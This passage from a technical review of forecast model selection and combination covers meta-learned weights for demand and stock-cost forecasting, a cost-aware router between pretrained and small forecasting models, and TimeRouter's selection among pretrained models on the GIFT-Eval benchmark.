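|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.461 | 0.603 | 0.804 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.485 | 0.618 | 0.809 |
| Median of all 12 | 0.478 | 0.605 | 0.819 |
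| FFORMA's 42 features | 0.413 | 0.583 | 0.801 |
| Nine features | 0.369 | 0.562 | 0.783 |
| Disagreement features | 0.359 | 0.563 | 0.779 |

The simple averages performed worse than the best single model, but learned weights improved on it by 20% or more at three months. On Walmart's data the gain was only about 3%, and the winner of M5 scored 0.774. The special features helped only on intermittent series. FFORMA's 42 features were slightly better on the 2,925 Walmart products with few zeros, so a firm with both kinds of product could keep two meta-learners.

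Most of the running time goes on fitting the 12 models, and removing the three slowest halves it. But dropping the least accurate models can make the combined forecast worse. When Li and colleagues did this with the "forecast islands" cut-off, the 12-month error on the Air Force data rose from 0.562 to 0.600. They found that the naive methods, though poor on their own, made an important contribution to the combination.

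### From accuracy to stock cost

A stock manager needs a forecast of a high quantile of demand rather than the average. To keep a product in stock 97.5% of the time, the manager holds the quantity that demand exceeds only 2.5% of the time. Li and colleagues used the pinball loss to train separate weights for four quantiles from 0.75 to 0.995. At the 0.975 quantile, this loss is 0.975 for each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.025 for each unit by which demand falls below it.

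On Walmart data at that quantile, the disagreement features scored 0.146, FFORMA's features 0.156 and the plain mean 0.168. On the Air Force data, the disagreement features improved on FFORMA's by under 1%. More accurate forecasts of high quantiles should lead to better stock decisions, but Li and colleagues did not simulate those decisions because neither dataset includes restocking rules.

Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, did simulate the cost, using the same kind of rule as in the spare-part example. They combined nine models' forecasts of the whole range of demand for 28,903 Walmart products. They set each product's weights from its own previous 28 days, without using features, to minimise either a statistical score or the stock cost directly.

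The table shows total cost divided by total sales. Each column uses a different ratio of the cost of a lost sale to the cost of an unsold unit.

| Method | 4 times | 9 times | 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, the best single model at 9 and 19 | 1.556 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| Equal weights | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights trained on a statistical score (DRPS) | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
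| Weights trained on stock cost | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |

Weights trained on DRPS scored 10% better on it than equal weights, but led to 1–2% higher stock costs. Weights trained on cost reduced it by only 0.3–1.3% compared with equal weights. The small gain fits the forecast combination puzzle, since 28 days of mostly zero sales provide little data for estimating nine weights. A meta-learner trained on all 28,903 products might do better, but this study didn't test one.

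Cost is also harder to train on than a statistical score. Stock comes in whole units, so a small change in the weights may leave the cost unchanged or make it jump. XGBoost and neural networks need a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, so Wang and colleagues had to use a slower search that tries many sets of weights.

### Choosing a model by its effect on a battery

A selector can avoid that difficulty, because it needs only the name of the model with the lowest cost. *Automating Value-Oriented Forecast Model Selection by Meta-learning* (Werling, Beichter and colleagues, 2024) tests this on houses with solar panels and a battery. Each household commits a day ahead to an hourly schedule for exchanging power with the grid, based on a forecast of its consumption minus its solar output. The battery then absorbs as much of the forecast error as it can, and the household pays for any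 remaining departure from the schedule.

That payment has a linear and a squared part. In one hour, a departure of 2 kWh costs 0.05 × 2² + 0.3 × 2 = €0.80, which the study multiplies by 2 or 10 to represent mild or severe penalties. The total cost also includes the cost of the schedule itself. Standard error measures don't capture this total, since a forecast error adds nothing to it if the battery can absorb the error.

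Werling and colleagues built a pool of seven forecasters by training one small neural network with different losses: absolute error, squared error, a mixture of the two called Huber loss, and the pinball loss at four quantiles. They had three years of data from 300 Australian houses. They trained the networks on the first two years and used the last year to find which one gave the lowest cost for each house. They then trained a classifier on 200 of the houses to predict that network from summary statistics of a house's past net consumption and its average daily profile, and tested it on the other 100.

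| Method | Daily cost, mild penalty | Daily cost, severe penalty | Seconds per new house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-error network for every house | €6.09 | €20.05 | 9.4 |
| Squared-error network for every house | €6.27 | €18.95 | 9.4 |
| Pinball 0.75 network for every house | €8.83 | €27.04 | 9.4 |
| Try all seven on each house's first two years | €5.92 | €17.67 | 287.1 |
| Meta-learner | €5.93 | €17.80 | 9.7 |

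The meta-learner beat the best single network by 2.6% under the mild penalty and 6% under the severe one, and it nearly matched the full search. The best single network changed with the penalty, from the absolute-error network to the squared-error one. The pinball 0.75 network had the lowest cost for more houses than any other network (34% and 37% of them under the two penalties), but using it everywhere cost over 40% more than the best single network, so it must have been very expensive for the remaining houses. Classification accuracy is a poor guide to regret for the same reason, because it counts how often a model is best without measuring how much worse it is the rest of the time.

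The meta-learner cut computing time by 97% compared with the full search. For each of seven networks, the full search takes 9.4 seconds for training and about 32 seconds to simulate two years of battery use. The meta-learner takes 0.3 seconds for the features and the classifier, then trains one network. If labelling each training house takes as long as the full search, the offline phase takes about 16 hours for 200 houses, and the time saved makes up for this after about 207 new houses.

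Two parts of the design weaken the evidence. The classifier learned from the other houses' costs in the test year, which a real operator would not know in advance, while the full search used only earlier years. The study also didn't include a meta-learner trained on forecast accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on cost.

### Promotions in shops

Grocery sales jump when a shop cuts the price or puts a product on display. In *Retail sales forecasting with meta-learning*, Ma and Fildes (2020) used three years of weekly sales of milk, beer, mayonnaise, yogurt, coffee and laundry detergent from 100 American stores. They cut the data into overlapping 55-week windows, fitted the models on the first 48 weeks of each and forecast the last seven. They trained the meta-learner on ten windows with 83,944 series and tested it on five later windows with 36,194. About a fifth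 of the weeks had a price cut.

The pool mixes five models fitted to each product separately with four global ones. The meta-learner is a neural network that takes the sales history in one channel and prices and promotions, including those planned for the next seven weeks, in another. It outputs a softmax weight for each model. Its loss is the squared error of the combined forecast divided by the average squared error of the nine models, so unlike FFORMA's loss, it falls when the models' errors cancel.

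The best single model, global gradient-boosted trees, had 15% lower error than exponential smoothing. The table gives each method's absolute error relative to that of the trees, averaged over series, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | All weeks | Promotion weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, neural network | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.984 |
| FFORMA, with promotion features | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
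| Equal weights, all nine | 0.986 | 0.974 | 1.001 |
| Equal weights, best four in training | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Neural network picks one model | 1.050 | 1.044 | 1.055 |

Learned weights reduced the error by 3% compared with the boosted trees and by 2% compared with equal weights. Picking one model per product was 5% worse than using the boosted trees for every product. One likely reason is that Ma and Fildes trained this selector on labels naming the best model for each product, and exponential smoothing was the best for more products than any other model, even though it was the worst in the pool on average.

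The best four models did little better than the trees alone because all four were global models with similar errors. Learned weights scored 0.982 with only the global models and 0.995 with only the individual ones, so much of the gain comes from mixing the two types.

The new network's advantage over FFORMA was less than 1%, and Ma and Fildes call the gains over the more sophisticated ensembles modest. They also ran FFORMA with the settings tuned for M4, which may have reduced its accuracy. Withholding promotion data from the meta-learner raised its error only from 0.968 to 0.970, probably because most of the forecasting models already account for promotions.

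Training the network is quick, at 50 passes of 10 to 30 seconds each on one graphics processor, but every forecast needs all nine models. A firm could run the boosted trees alone, with an error about 3% higher. The other eight models reduce the error by 5% in promotion weeks and under 2% in other weeks. Because the firm knows its promotion calendar in advance, it could run them only for products about to go on promotion.

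## Choosing between a cheap and an expensive model before running either

Pretrained forecasting models make it harder to run every model in a pool, because a single forecast can take thousands of times as long as a small network's. In *The Complexity Router*, Kavin Soni, Vamshi Guduguntla and Debanshu Das timed two pretrained models of about 200 million parameters against two small networks trained on the data at hand. On a graphics processor, TimesFM 2.5 forecast 3.5 series a second and Chronos forecast 0.6. On an ordinary processor, PatchTST, a small transformer, forecast 111 series a second, and DLinear, which passes the trend and the rest of a series through simple linear layers, forecast 7,870.

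At those speeds, 30,000 products take 4 seconds with DLinear, 2.4 hours with TimesFM and 14 hours with Chronos. One Chronos forecast takes as long as about 13,000 DLinear forecasts. FFORMA, or a router that runs the whole pool before choosing, would have to run Chronos on every series. The Complexity Router and FFORMS choose a model from each series' features and run only that one.

### How the router decides

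Soni and colleagues randomly split the series into 40% for calibration and 60% for testing, which gives 1,690 and 2,537 series on M4's daily data. On the calibration series, Chronos did best among the pretrained models and DLinear did best among the small networks, so they kept those two. Below, Chronos is the expensive model and DLinear is the cheap one.

The router computes four features from each training history. The table shows them for the eight quarters of sales used in earlier examples, next to the thresholds that Soni and colleagues found for M4's daily series. Thresholds for daily data don't apply to quarterly sales, so the comparison is only an illustration.

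| Feature | What it is | Eight quarters | Vote for the expensive model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the power is spread over cycles of different lengths, not rescaled to 0–1 | 0.25 | at least 0.398 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.31 | at least 0.407 |
| Seasonal autocorrelation | Correlation between each value and the one a season earlier | 0.993 | at least 0.994 |
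| Trend strength | Share of the variance that a straight line explains | 0.40 | never |

They labelled each calibration series with whichever model had the lower MASE. They then sorted the series by one feature, split them into ten equal groups, and set the threshold where the expensive model first won more than 60% of a group. For trend strength, they looked for such a group among the series with weak trends, found none, and so applied no condition on that feature.

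Each feature past its threshold counts as one vote for the model that needs more compute, and the number of votes required to choose that model is adjustable. Requiring one vote gave the lowest calibration error in 98 of 100 random splits. The eight quarters get no votes, so they would go to the model that needs less compute.

The alternative is a logistic regression. It rescales each feature to a common spread, giving $z_1$ to $z_4$, and estimates the probability that the expensive model will win:

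$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1z_1+b_2z_2+b_3z_3+b_4z_4)}}$$

The weights *b* come from the calibration series. A series goes to the expensive model if *p* is at least 0.5, and raising that cutoff sends fewer series to it. Computing the features takes about 0.9 milliseconds per series.

The four votes probably work more like two. The entropy formula as printed includes the zero-frequency term, which is the mean of the series. As a result, a series that behaves like a random walk and has a coefficient of variation of 0.407 has an entropy of about 0.40, almost exactly the entropy threshold. Used alone, these two features send 24.2% and 24.1% of series to the expensive model. The other working condition, a correlation of 0.994 between days a week apart, is more likely to pick out smooth, slow-moving series than ones with a strong weekly pattern.

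### What it gained on daily M4 data

The table shows the 2,537 test series from the main split. The oracle ranks series by how much the expensive model actually helped.

| Method | Series sent to the expensive model | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model for every series | 0% | 1.233 |
| Expensive model for every series | 100% | 1.206 |
| Random choice | 31.6% | 1.225 |
| Vote rule, one vote needed | 31.6% | 1.179 |
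| Vote rule, two votes needed | 23.9% | 1.195 |
| Logistic regression | 51.6% | 1.172 |
| Oracle, same share as the vote rule | 31.6% | 1.072 |
| Oracle, best share | 50.3% | 1.059 |

The vote rule was 2% more accurate than using the expensive model everywhere, and it made 68% fewer expensive calls. It could do better than either model alone because the expensive model won on only 50.3% of series. The expensive model won on 61.0% of the series that the rule sent to it, and it would have won on 45.3% of the rest. The rule sorted series only modestly well, but that is enough when the two models are nearly tied on average. It closed 30% of the gap between random choice and an oracle, with both sending the same share of series to the expensive model as the rule did.

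The logistic regression had a lower error because it used the expensive model more often. When Soni and colleagues made it use that model only as often as the vote rule did, its error was 1.179, the same as the vote rule's. Seasonal autocorrelation alone gave an error of 1.183 while using the expensive model 19.1% of the time, so a firm could use that one feature and lose very little accuracy.

The one-vote rule beat the expensive model in all 100 splits, and the two-vote rule in 63. All the splits reuse forecasts from models trained once, so they show that the thresholds are stable, but not that retrained models would give the same result.

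Soni and colleagues also tested a mixed portfolio by adding 862 hourly series from Californian road sensors, on which TimesFM scored 0.621 and DLinear 1.118. On the mixed test set, DLinear scored 1.205, TimesFM 1.086, the vote rule 1.081 with a 50.3% share, and the logistic regression 1.060 with a 52.0% share. On this set, the regression also beat the vote rule at equal shares, in 93% of splits.

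A firm could get much of that gain without a router. The vote rule sent every traffic series to the expensive model, and a firm knows which of its series come from road sensors. Using the expensive model for traffic and the cheap one for M4 would score about 1.12 with a 17% share, achieving roughly 70% of the improvement from using the expensive model everywhere.

### The break-even cost ratio

The general cost formula becomes simple with two models. Let a cheap forecast cost 1 unit and an expensive one *R* units. Let ε be the cost of the features and α the share of series that go to the expensive model. The average cost per series is

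$$\alpha R+(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon$$

Routing costs less than using the expensive model for everything if this is below *R*. Moving the terms in *R* to one side gives $(1-\alpha)R>(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon$, and dividing by the share that stays cheap gives

$$R>1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}$$

The features take 0.9 ms and a DLinear forecast 0.13 ms, so ε is about 7. With α at 31%, the break-even ratio is 1 + 7/0.69, or about 11. The logistic regression keeps fewer series cheap, and its break-even ratio is about 15. The table gives the cost of routing as a fraction of the cost of using the expensive model for every series:

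| Expensive forecast costs | Vote rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a cheap one | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 100 times | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times | 0.32 | 0.51 |

When one model needs far more compute than the other, the compute used by routing, as a fraction of running the more demanding model on every series, approaches the share of calls sent to that model. Routing always uses at least as much compute as running DLinear alone. When the more demanding model needs 100 times the compute of DLinear, routing uses 39 times as much as DLinear alone and lowers the error by 4%.

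The ratio can mislead, because ε is also measured in cheap forecasts. If $c_E$, $c_C$ and $c_F$ are the times for an expensive forecast, a cheap forecast and the features, the same condition reads

$$(1-\alpha)(c_E-c_C)>c_F$$

If computing the features takes 0.9 ms and 31% of series go to the slower model, routing takes less time than running the slower model on every series when that model takes at least 1.3 ms longer than the faster one. This holds even if the ratio of their run times is far below 11.

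The initial calibration requires running Chronos on 1,690 series, which takes about 47 minutes at the measured speed. Routing 30,000 products then saves over nine hours every Monday. A firm has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes either model or adds a different kind of product.

### How expensive is the expensive model?

Soni and colleagues timed the pretrained models on a graphics processor, possibly one series at a time, and the small networks on an ordinary processor. They therefore treat the ratio of these times as something to vary, and warn that routing would not be worthwhile if the pretrained model needs little compute or if the processor handles many series at once in efficient batches.

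Their warning matters because later measurements show much faster forecasts. *Timestral* (2026) describes a family of pretrained models from Mistral AI. The largest has 209 million parameters, about as many as TimesFM 2.5. It forecasts 3.5 series a second on one core of an ordinary server processor, the speed that Soni and colleagues measured for TimesFM on a graphics processor. On one H100, a far more powerful graphics processor, it forecasts 3,650 series a second in batches, or 0.27 ms each. Computing the router's features would take three times as long as the forecast that routing might avoid. But an hour on an H100 costs more than an hour on one core. If it cost 50 times as much, each forecast would cost the same as 14 ms of core time, and routing would save money again.

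The ratio is also large when both models run on the same hardware, at least without big batches. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) ran a pretrained model and a tiny neural network on one graphics processor. The pretrained model took 13.4 ms per call and the tiny network took 0.29 ms, a ratio of 46. The task was detecting engine faults rather than forecasting, and the pretrained model was much worse at it.

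Statistical models are a different matter, because the "cheap" option can be the slow one. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, timed Google's newer TimesFM-3 and four classical methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations:

| Method | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.8 |
| Theta | 9.1 |
| TimesFM-3, consumer graphics processor | 24.9 |
| TimesFM-3, ordinary processor with 12 threads | 47.1 |
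| Automatic exponential smoothing | 107 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2,370 |

For 30,000 products, automatic ARIMA would need nearly 20 hours on one core, and TimesFM-3 would need about 12 minutes on a common gaming graphics processor. Using a router to send 31% of the series to TimesFM-3 and the rest to theta would cut the average time per series from 24.9 ms to 14.9 ms. This would save the firm five minutes every Monday, which hardly justifies maintaining a router.

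*fev-bench* (2025), a public forecasting benchmark, shows the same reversal on a larger scale. The pretrained model Chronos-2 had a median run time of 0.8 seconds for 100 series, compared with 147 seconds for an ensemble of statistical models. Chronos-2 had more than twice the ensemble's skill score, which measures how far a method improves on a simple baseline. The ensemble failed on four tasks because it exceeded a six-hour limit.

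A comparison of compute should include training as well as forecasting. For energy data, *FETS Benchmark* (2026) compares pretrained models, which need no training on each series, with decision-tree models, which must be trained, and finds no computational drawback to the pretrained ones. Slower pretrained models do not necessarily forecast better. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) plots accuracy against speed for nine configurations and finds no relationship between the two.

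### Weak points in the router's test

The M4 gain depends on a gap of only 0.027 between the two models. Soni and colleagues didn't fix the random seeds when they trained their small networks. Two runs of DLinear on the traffic data scored 1.165 and 1.118, a difference of 0.047, which is larger than the M4 gap. Retraining DLinear could therefore change which series the router should send to each model.

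The pretrained models also received only the last 30 days of each M4 series, while the router computed its features on the full history of at least 93 days. Ebrahim and colleagues measured the effect of a short history on 1,000 monthly M4 series. Using all the observations instead of the last 24 improved TimesFM-3's MASE by 11%, from 1.046 to 0.929. Daily series may benefit less, but even a fraction of that improvement would exceed the router's 2% advantage over the expensive model.

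The pool contains no theta, exponential smoothing, ARIMA or random walk. This matters on daily M4 data, where the random walk with drift beat FFORMS in earlier tests. One of the router's working conditions sends smooth, slow-moving series to the expensive model, and a random walk is hardest to beat on these series. If the pool included a random walk, part of the 31.6% might need neither network.

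One experiment could fix both problems if it used longer histories and included a few statistical models in the pool. It would also need a second large dataset on which the models perform similarly. Besides M4 and the traffic data, Soni and colleagues used only two tiny datasets. On seven series from electricity transformers, both small networks beat both pretrained models, but that is too few series to support a routing rule.

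### When a pretrained model is worth having

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much training data an ordinary method needs to match a pretrained model. Across 30 datasets, they trained four ordinary methods (seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost) on 2% to 100% of the available history and compared the best of them with the best of six pretrained models.

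The pretrained models beat the ordinary methods at every training size on 16 datasets. Ordinary methods overtook them with 5% of the history or less on six datasets, and needed at least 20% on the other eight. Those six were mostly smooth, persistent series such as exchange rates, and a simple extrapolation won on all of them. This supports the suspicion about the router's pool. Even with the full history, no single ordinary method was best on more than 11 datasets.

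These counts probably overstate how well the pretrained models would do in practice, since a firm has to choose one of the six before it knows which is best. Jerome and Simon also averaged each collection of many series into a single series. This smooths out the noise of individual products, so the results apply better to a firm's total sales than to its 30,000 separate sales series.

One study found a rule that needs no trial run, which is to start with a pretrained model when the training history has fewer than 700 observations and at least slight seasonality. Part of a short history is too little data to fit other models well. The rule applied to ten datasets, and on five of them an ordinary method overtook the pretrained model as the history grew. On one monthly dataset, ARIMA ended with a MASE of 0.60, against 2.06 for the pretrained model.

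Ebrahim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about short histories by simulating 7,200 series from nine known processes. For every process and length, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. Automatic ARIMA's error reached 2.22 times that of the best method on monthly series with only two years of data, where it almost never fitted a seasonal model. With four or more years, ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 did no better than simple summaries of past sales. TimesFM-3 rarely fails badly, which suits a firm with thousands of products and nobody to check each one.

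On real data the advantage was small. The table gives OWA on the official test period for the same 1,000 monthly M4 series:

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN, the M4 winner | 0.848 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

FFORMA, from 2018, still beat every pretrained model in the test. It had the advantage of training on M4, and in the competition it took roughly a thousand times as long per series as TimesFM-3. For a firm, a 4% lower OWA may not justify the extra computing time. The pretrained models may also have trained on some M4 data, so Ebrahim and colleagues added 101 American economic series and forecast a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had the lowest MASE there, 0.540 against 0.607, though the difference was not statistically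 significant.

A model's licence may determine the choice regardless of accuracy or compute. Google released TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only, so a retailer would need a separate licence or a different model, such as Chronos-2.

### Can features show in advance which model will win?

In *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a model by a single feature, spectral predictability (Ω). Ω is one minus the spectral entropy (scaled from 0 to 1), so regular series score high. They compared Ω with published results for 51 models on 28 datasets. When Ω was above 0.5, the pretrained models they class as "zero-shot" had errors 20–60% lower than those of statistical models and other neural networks. When Ω was below 0.4, these models had no clear advantage, and Wang and colleagues recommend a model that needs less compute.

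The evidence for the rule is mixed. The correlation between Ω and the pretrained models' advantage over statistical models had a magnitude of only 0.23, which could easily arise by chance with 28 datasets. On one dataset with an Ω of 0.66, statistical models beat pretrained ones by nearly 50%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, DLinear's lead over networks adapted from language models grew as Ω rose. They advise using Ω only on stable series with more than 1,000 observations, which excludes most monthly and weekly sales series.

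The rule also seems to contradict the router, which sends high-entropy series to the expensive model, while Wang and colleagues would send low-entropy ones. The difference may come from how each method treats the mean. Wang and colleagues remove the mean first, so a series that drifts slowly has low entropy and a high Ω. The router's formula keeps the mean, so the same series has high entropy if it has drifted far enough.

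*The Spectrum Is Not Enough* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) proves that a score computed from a series' spectrum can't show how much more accurate a nonlinear model would be than the best linear one. The spectrum records the size of each wave in the series but not where its peaks fall. If a forecaster keeps the sizes and shifts every wave at random, the new series has the same spectrum, and the best linear forecast is as accurate as before. But recurring shapes that a nonlinear model could use, such as a spike that always follows a dip, disappear.

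The tests covered seven datasets. On electricity data, looking up similar stretches of the past cut the squared error by 33% for the median series, but raised it by 35% on the shuffled versions. Pretrained models kept the part of their gain that a linear model with the same history could match, and lost the small remainder.

This result matters for the router because its cheap model, DLinear, is linear, and the only three features that ever vote on M4 depend almost entirely on the mean and the spectrum. The features can still help when DLinear does worse than the best linear forecast for a particular series, as it often will because it is trained on 4,227 series at once. But they miss the advantage that only a nonlinear model can offer, which may partly explain the gap between the router's 1.179 and the oracle's 1.072.

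Two direct tests found that features were almost no help in predicting which model would do better. Jerome and Simon trained a random forest on series length, seasonal strength, noise and autocorrelation to predict which of their three groups a dataset belonged to. It was right for 40% of datasets, compared with 53% for always guessing that the pretrained model wins, but there were only thirty datasets to train on. Ebrahim and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,000 M4 series. For each one, they found the ten simulated series with the most similar features and used these to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA. The correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes was 0.06.

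Soni and colleagues did better than this partly because they calibrated on series from the dataset they were forecasting, rather than on simulations or unrelated datasets. Jerome and Simon also recommend a trial on the firm's own data wherever their short-history rule doesn't apply, with the ordinary methods trained on 5–10% of the history. A trial with a fast pretrained model is quick. At the speed Ebrahim and colleagues measured, TimesFM-3 would forecast a calibration sample of 1,690 products in 42 seconds.

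## Choosing among several pretrained models

The Complexity Router chooses between one pretrained model and one small network, mostly to save compute. A firm that has settled on pretrained models instead has dozens to choose from, and the best ones differ in average error by only a few percent. Choosing a model for each series can improve accuracy, but it can take several times as much compute as using one model for all of them.

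### The GIFT-Eval benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from a public benchmark with its own leaderboard. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, gathered 144,000 series from 23 datasets in seven fields, including energy, transport, sales and cloud computing. Each combination of a dataset, a data frequency and a forecast horizon is one task, which makes 97 tasks. For each task, the leaderboard divides a model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive method, then takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios:

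$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{97}\frac{\text{MASE}_j}{\text{MASE}_j^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/97}$$

If a model's ratios on two tasks are 0.5 and 0.9, its score over the two is √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67. A score of 0.70 means the model's typical error is 30% below the seasonal naive method's.

The leaderboard gives every task the same weight, however many series it contains. The M4 competition supplies about 100,000 of the series but only six of the tasks. Only four tasks use sales data, so the leaderboard is a rough guide for a firm with 30,000 products.

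Pretrained models err on different series partly because they differ in training data and design. In tests by Aksu and colleagues, TimesFM and Chronos did well over short horizons but fell behind over longer ones. At the time, both built a long forecast piece by piece from their own earlier predictions, so errors accumulated.

In *Synapse*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a perfect chooser could use the differences between pretrained models. Their oracle picks the most accurate of six models at every future time step. It switched models at more than half of the steps on transport data and at 14% on economic data, and it often picked models that were weak overall. But some of this switching must be due to chance. If six equally good models had independent errors, the most accurate one would change at about five steps in six, and no meta-learner could predict those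 changes.

### How TimeRouter decides

*TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for four pretrained models: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. The router takes 305 numbers as input for each series.

| Inputs | How many | Need forecasts from the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the history, such as trend slope, autocorrelation and length, plus the horizon | 31 | No |
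| The history itself, rescaled and resampled to 128 points | 128 | No |
| Each model's recent error, its rank and its gap to the best, plus six summaries of the pool | 18 | Yes |
| Each model's forecast, rescaled and resampled to 32 points | 128 | Yes |

The recent errors are MASE scores from a cross-validation with a single window, at the end of the history.

The training table has about 155,000 rows from GIFT-Eval's training data, each labelled with the model that had the lowest error. Like the labels in FFORMS, these don't reflect regret. For each model in the pool, a separate XGBoost classifier learns to estimate whether that model was the best. Ning and colleagues left out every row on which even the best model had a MASE above 1, so the classifiers never trained on the hardest series, which do appear in the test.

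For a new series, the router divides the four classifiers' outputs by their total, which gives shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ that sum to one. A gate then decides whether to trust the highest share. It uses two numbers:

$$m=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)},\qquad d=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\text{std}_k\!\left(\frac{F_{k,t}}{s}\right)$$

The margin *m* is the gap between the two highest shares. The diversity *d* measures how much the models disagree, where $F_{k,t}$ is model *k*'s forecast for step *t*, *s* is the scale of the series, and the standard deviation runs across the models. If *m* is below 0.12 or *d* is below 0.02, the router uses a weighted average of all four forecasts. Otherwise it uses the forecast of the model with the highest share. Ning and colleagues found the two thresholds by trying 80 combinations on the training data, always holding out whole tasks.

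The average gives more weight to models with a lower recent error $e_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{1/e_k}{\sum_j 1/e_j}$$

Here is an invented case with four models, a horizon of two weeks and a scale of 50:

| Model | Classifier output | Share | Recent MASE | Weight in the average | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 100 | 110 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 104 | 100 |
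| C | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 96 | 90 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 100 | 100 |

The margin is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The standard deviation across models is 2.8 in the first week and 7.1 in the second, an average of 4.95. The diversity is therefore 4.95/50 = 0.099. Both are above their thresholds, and the router uses model A's forecasts of 100 and 110.

If the two highest shares had been 0.36 and 0.30, the margin would have been too small to choose one model, and the router would have used the weighted averages, 100.1 and 100.6. It would also have averaged if the forecasts had differed by less than about one unit, because choosing among similar forecasts gains little.

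### What the routing gained

TimeRouter scored 0.6765 on GIFT-Eval. Chronos-2, the best single model in the comparison, scored 0.6978, so routing lowered the error by 3%. Ning and colleagues repeated the test with every smaller pool of two or three of the same models:

| Pool | Score |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 alone | 0.6978 |
| Best two: Chronos-2 and Sundial | 0.6847 |
| Best three: Chronos-2, Sundial and PatchTST-FM | 0.6807 |
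| All four | 0.6765 |

Adding a second model improved the score more than adding the third and fourth combined. Sundial is the weakest of the four on its own, at 0.7502, yet it was the best partner for Chronos-2. PatchTST-FM is much better alone (0.7069), but with Chronos-2 it reached only 0.6863. A partner that errs on different series can improve the score more than a more accurate one. This has limits, since FlowState and Sundial together scored 0.7082, worse than Chronos-2 alone. The best pair and the best three also look a little better than they should, because they were chosen using the test scores.

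Without the gate, the router always used the model with the highest share, and its error rose by only 0.0013. The gate lowered the error by 0.0090 on long-horizon tasks and 0.0014 on medium ones, but raised it by 0.0014 on short ones. Ning and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, which grows with the horizon and makes averaging safer. All four sales tasks have short horizons, so a retailer might do as well without the gate.

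The type of classifier mattered more. Two kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a small neural network all scored between 0.6762 and 0.6787. Logistic regression, the only linear classifier, scored 0.6836, which is 1% worse than the trees but 2% better than Chronos-2. The nonlinear classifiers' advantage suggests that the inputs interact. For example, a model's low recent error may be a better guide on a long, regular series than on a short, noisy one, and a linear rule can't represent that.

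Ning and colleagues don't report the score of the weighted average when it is used for every series. That would require the same forecasts but no classifiers or training. The 3% gain may come mostly from choosing well, or the average alone may achieve much of it. The same question applies to FFORMA, where a median of four simple models came within about 1% of the learned weights.

### Eight forecasts to use one

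TimeRouter often uses a single model's forecast, but it needs forecasts from all four models in its pool to choose that model. Almost half of its inputs (146 of 305) depend on forecasts from the pool, as does the diversity that the gate checks. Measuring the recent errors requires a second forecast from each model, with the end of the history hidden, which brings the total to eight forecasts for each series.

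The published time of 9.9 ms per series covers only the features and the classifiers. Ebrahim and colleagues measured 25 ms per forecast for TimesFM-3 on a gaming graphics processor. At that speed, eight forecasts would take about 200 ms. For 30,000 products, the whole process would take about an hour and three quarters, with routing making up 5% of that time, compared with 12 minutes for one model. The models in TimeRouter's pool may be faster or slower than TimesFM-3, but the ratio of roughly eight to one would hold for any four models of similar speed.

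The firm can halve this time by storing its old forecasts. A four-week forecast made four Mondays ago didn't use the four weeks of sales that the router would now have to hide, and the firm already knows those sales. It can therefore calculate the recent errors without making new forecasts, which cuts the time to about 55 minutes.

The router might save more compute if its classifiers were trained only on the 159 inputs that describe the history. It could then choose a model before running any, as FFORMS does, and make one forecast per series. Ning and colleagues did not test this or show how much accuracy depends on the other 146 inputs. History-based features did poorly in earlier tests of pretrained models, which suggests that the loss of accuracy could be large.

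### Fewer models, or all of them at every step

ZooCast represents series and models as embeddings (lists of numbers) and selects the few models that best match a series, so the firm apparently has to run only those models. Ning and colleagues report a score of 0.6920 for ZooCast, 0.8% better than Chronos-2.

Several systems leave the choice to a language model. MoiraiAgent uses one with 3 billion parameters, trained further for this task, to pick a model for each series, and it scored 0.6887. TSOrchestra uses a similar language model to combine several forecasting models. It scored 0.6768, only 0.0003 from TimeRouter's score, which is too little to matter in practice. Ning and colleagues measured MoiraiAgent's selection time at 473 ms per series on a graphics processor, again excluding the forecasts. At that rate, selection for 30,000 products would take almost four hours, compared with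 five minutes for TimeRouter's classifiers.

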